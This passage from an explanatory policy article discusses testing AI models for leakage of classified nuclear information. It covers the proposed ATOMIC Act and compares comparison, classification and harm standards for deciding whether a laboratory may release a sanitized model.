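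A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would make such testing a formal program. The bill is dated 27 July and sponsored by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The national laboratories would test advanced models for problems that include generating sensitive nuclear information, and developers would have to give the laboratories secure access, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year program. According to Deseret News (2026), the tests would take place before public deployment.

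According to the sponsors' summary, the bill provides for evaluation, technical standards and advice on further legislation. The summary doesn't mention classifying a model's outputs or set a threshold for counting a model as containing Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson had asked for clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers could use. The bill covers only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, so it wouldn't cover a small company that releases open weights. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

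### Three standards for release

With no official threshold, a laboratory could judge its sanitized model by several standards. A comparison standard would allow release if the model adds nothing to what public models can already do. A classification standard would forbid release if the model reveals anything classified, whatever its source. A harm standard would base the decision on how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon. These standards give different results even for simple cases.

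| What the model can do | Comparison | Classification | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a classified impurity level that no public model gives | Withhold | Withhold | Depends on its use to a designer |
| Give a classified explanation that public models also give | Release | Withhold | Release, if it adds no help |
| Recite unclassified sample numbers from the archive | Withhold, if applied strictly | Release | Release |
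| Solve unclassified heat-flow problems better than public models | Withhold, if applied strictly | Release | Depends on the problems |

The best argument for the comparison standard is that secrecy has to achieve something. If anyone can get the explanation for Alloy K from a public model in a minute, withholding the laboratory's model barely changes the chance that a weapon designer learns it, but does deprive suppliers and university researchers of a useful tool.

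The main objection is that releasing the model may confirm public models' answers. This objection is weaker than it looks if the finding is sound, because a model that is right exactly as often as its publicly trained twin, with the same confidence and the same mistakes, contains nothing from the classified files that could confirm an answer. But every test has a margin of error, and the reviewers may have missed a small preference for one answer that a patient outsider could find.

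Margins can also add up over successive releases. Suppose the laboratory may release a model that scores up to 1 point above the best public one. Once released, that model becomes the public standard for the next review, so ten releases could raise the standard by 10 points without any model failing review. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each model only with models that have no classified training anywhere in their history, including training on text written by models trained on classified data.

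The law supports the classification standard. Publication doesn't declassify Restricted Data, and someone else's release of it doesn't give a reviewer the authority to release it too. The standard is also more stable, because its results don't depend on which models companies have recently released.

Taken literally, though, it would block nearly any capable model. Imagine that a laboratory downloads a public model and, without training it further, offers a copy to a supplier. If the model can work out the explanation for Alloy K, the copy fails the review. Yet withholding it would protect nothing, because the supplier could download the original from the same website.

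The government could avoid the problem by declassifying the explanation. Anyone may propose this in writing, and the director of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides, using the same criteria as for classifying new information. If several public models produce the explanation, that would be good evidence that it is widely known or readily apparent. But declassifying a single explanation would publicly confirm that it is correct. Declassifying a broader subject would reveal less about any single claim, but it would also release more information. The government did something similar with laser fusion in 1972, when it let Nuckolls speak publicly about the subject and then publish a paper. KMS lost much of its commercial advantage as a result.

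The harm standard is closest to the purpose of secrecy. It would not depend on the sample numbers, and it could catch a model whose unclassified skills were dangerous, which the classification standard would miss. It resembles two existing criteria for classifying information, which are whether publication would significantly help adversaries and whether it would help terrorists.

Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers build a nuclear weapon with and without the model. Testers would have to use substitute tasks and expert opinion, and the three chemistry experts who judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely about how much it helped. Reviewers must also decide what to measure the help against. Counting only help beyond what public models give has the same problems as comparing the model with public ones. If reviewers instead count all the help a model gives, public models may fail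 too, in which case withholding one more achieves little.

Zhang and Henderson end with a similar doubt. They write that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on intervening at later stages. John Aristotle Phillips had made a related point about his student bomb design, which he hoped would show the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

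An American weapons laboratory can't choose among these standards, because it must follow the classification rules until someone with authority changes a fact's status. It can still use the other two standards to decide which changes to request. For Alloy K, public models give the explanation, which by itself may be of little use to a weapon designer. The laboratory could therefore propose declassifying the explanation while keeping the impurity level of 437 parts per million secret. Even if the department agreed, the laboratory would have to remove the figure before sharing the model.
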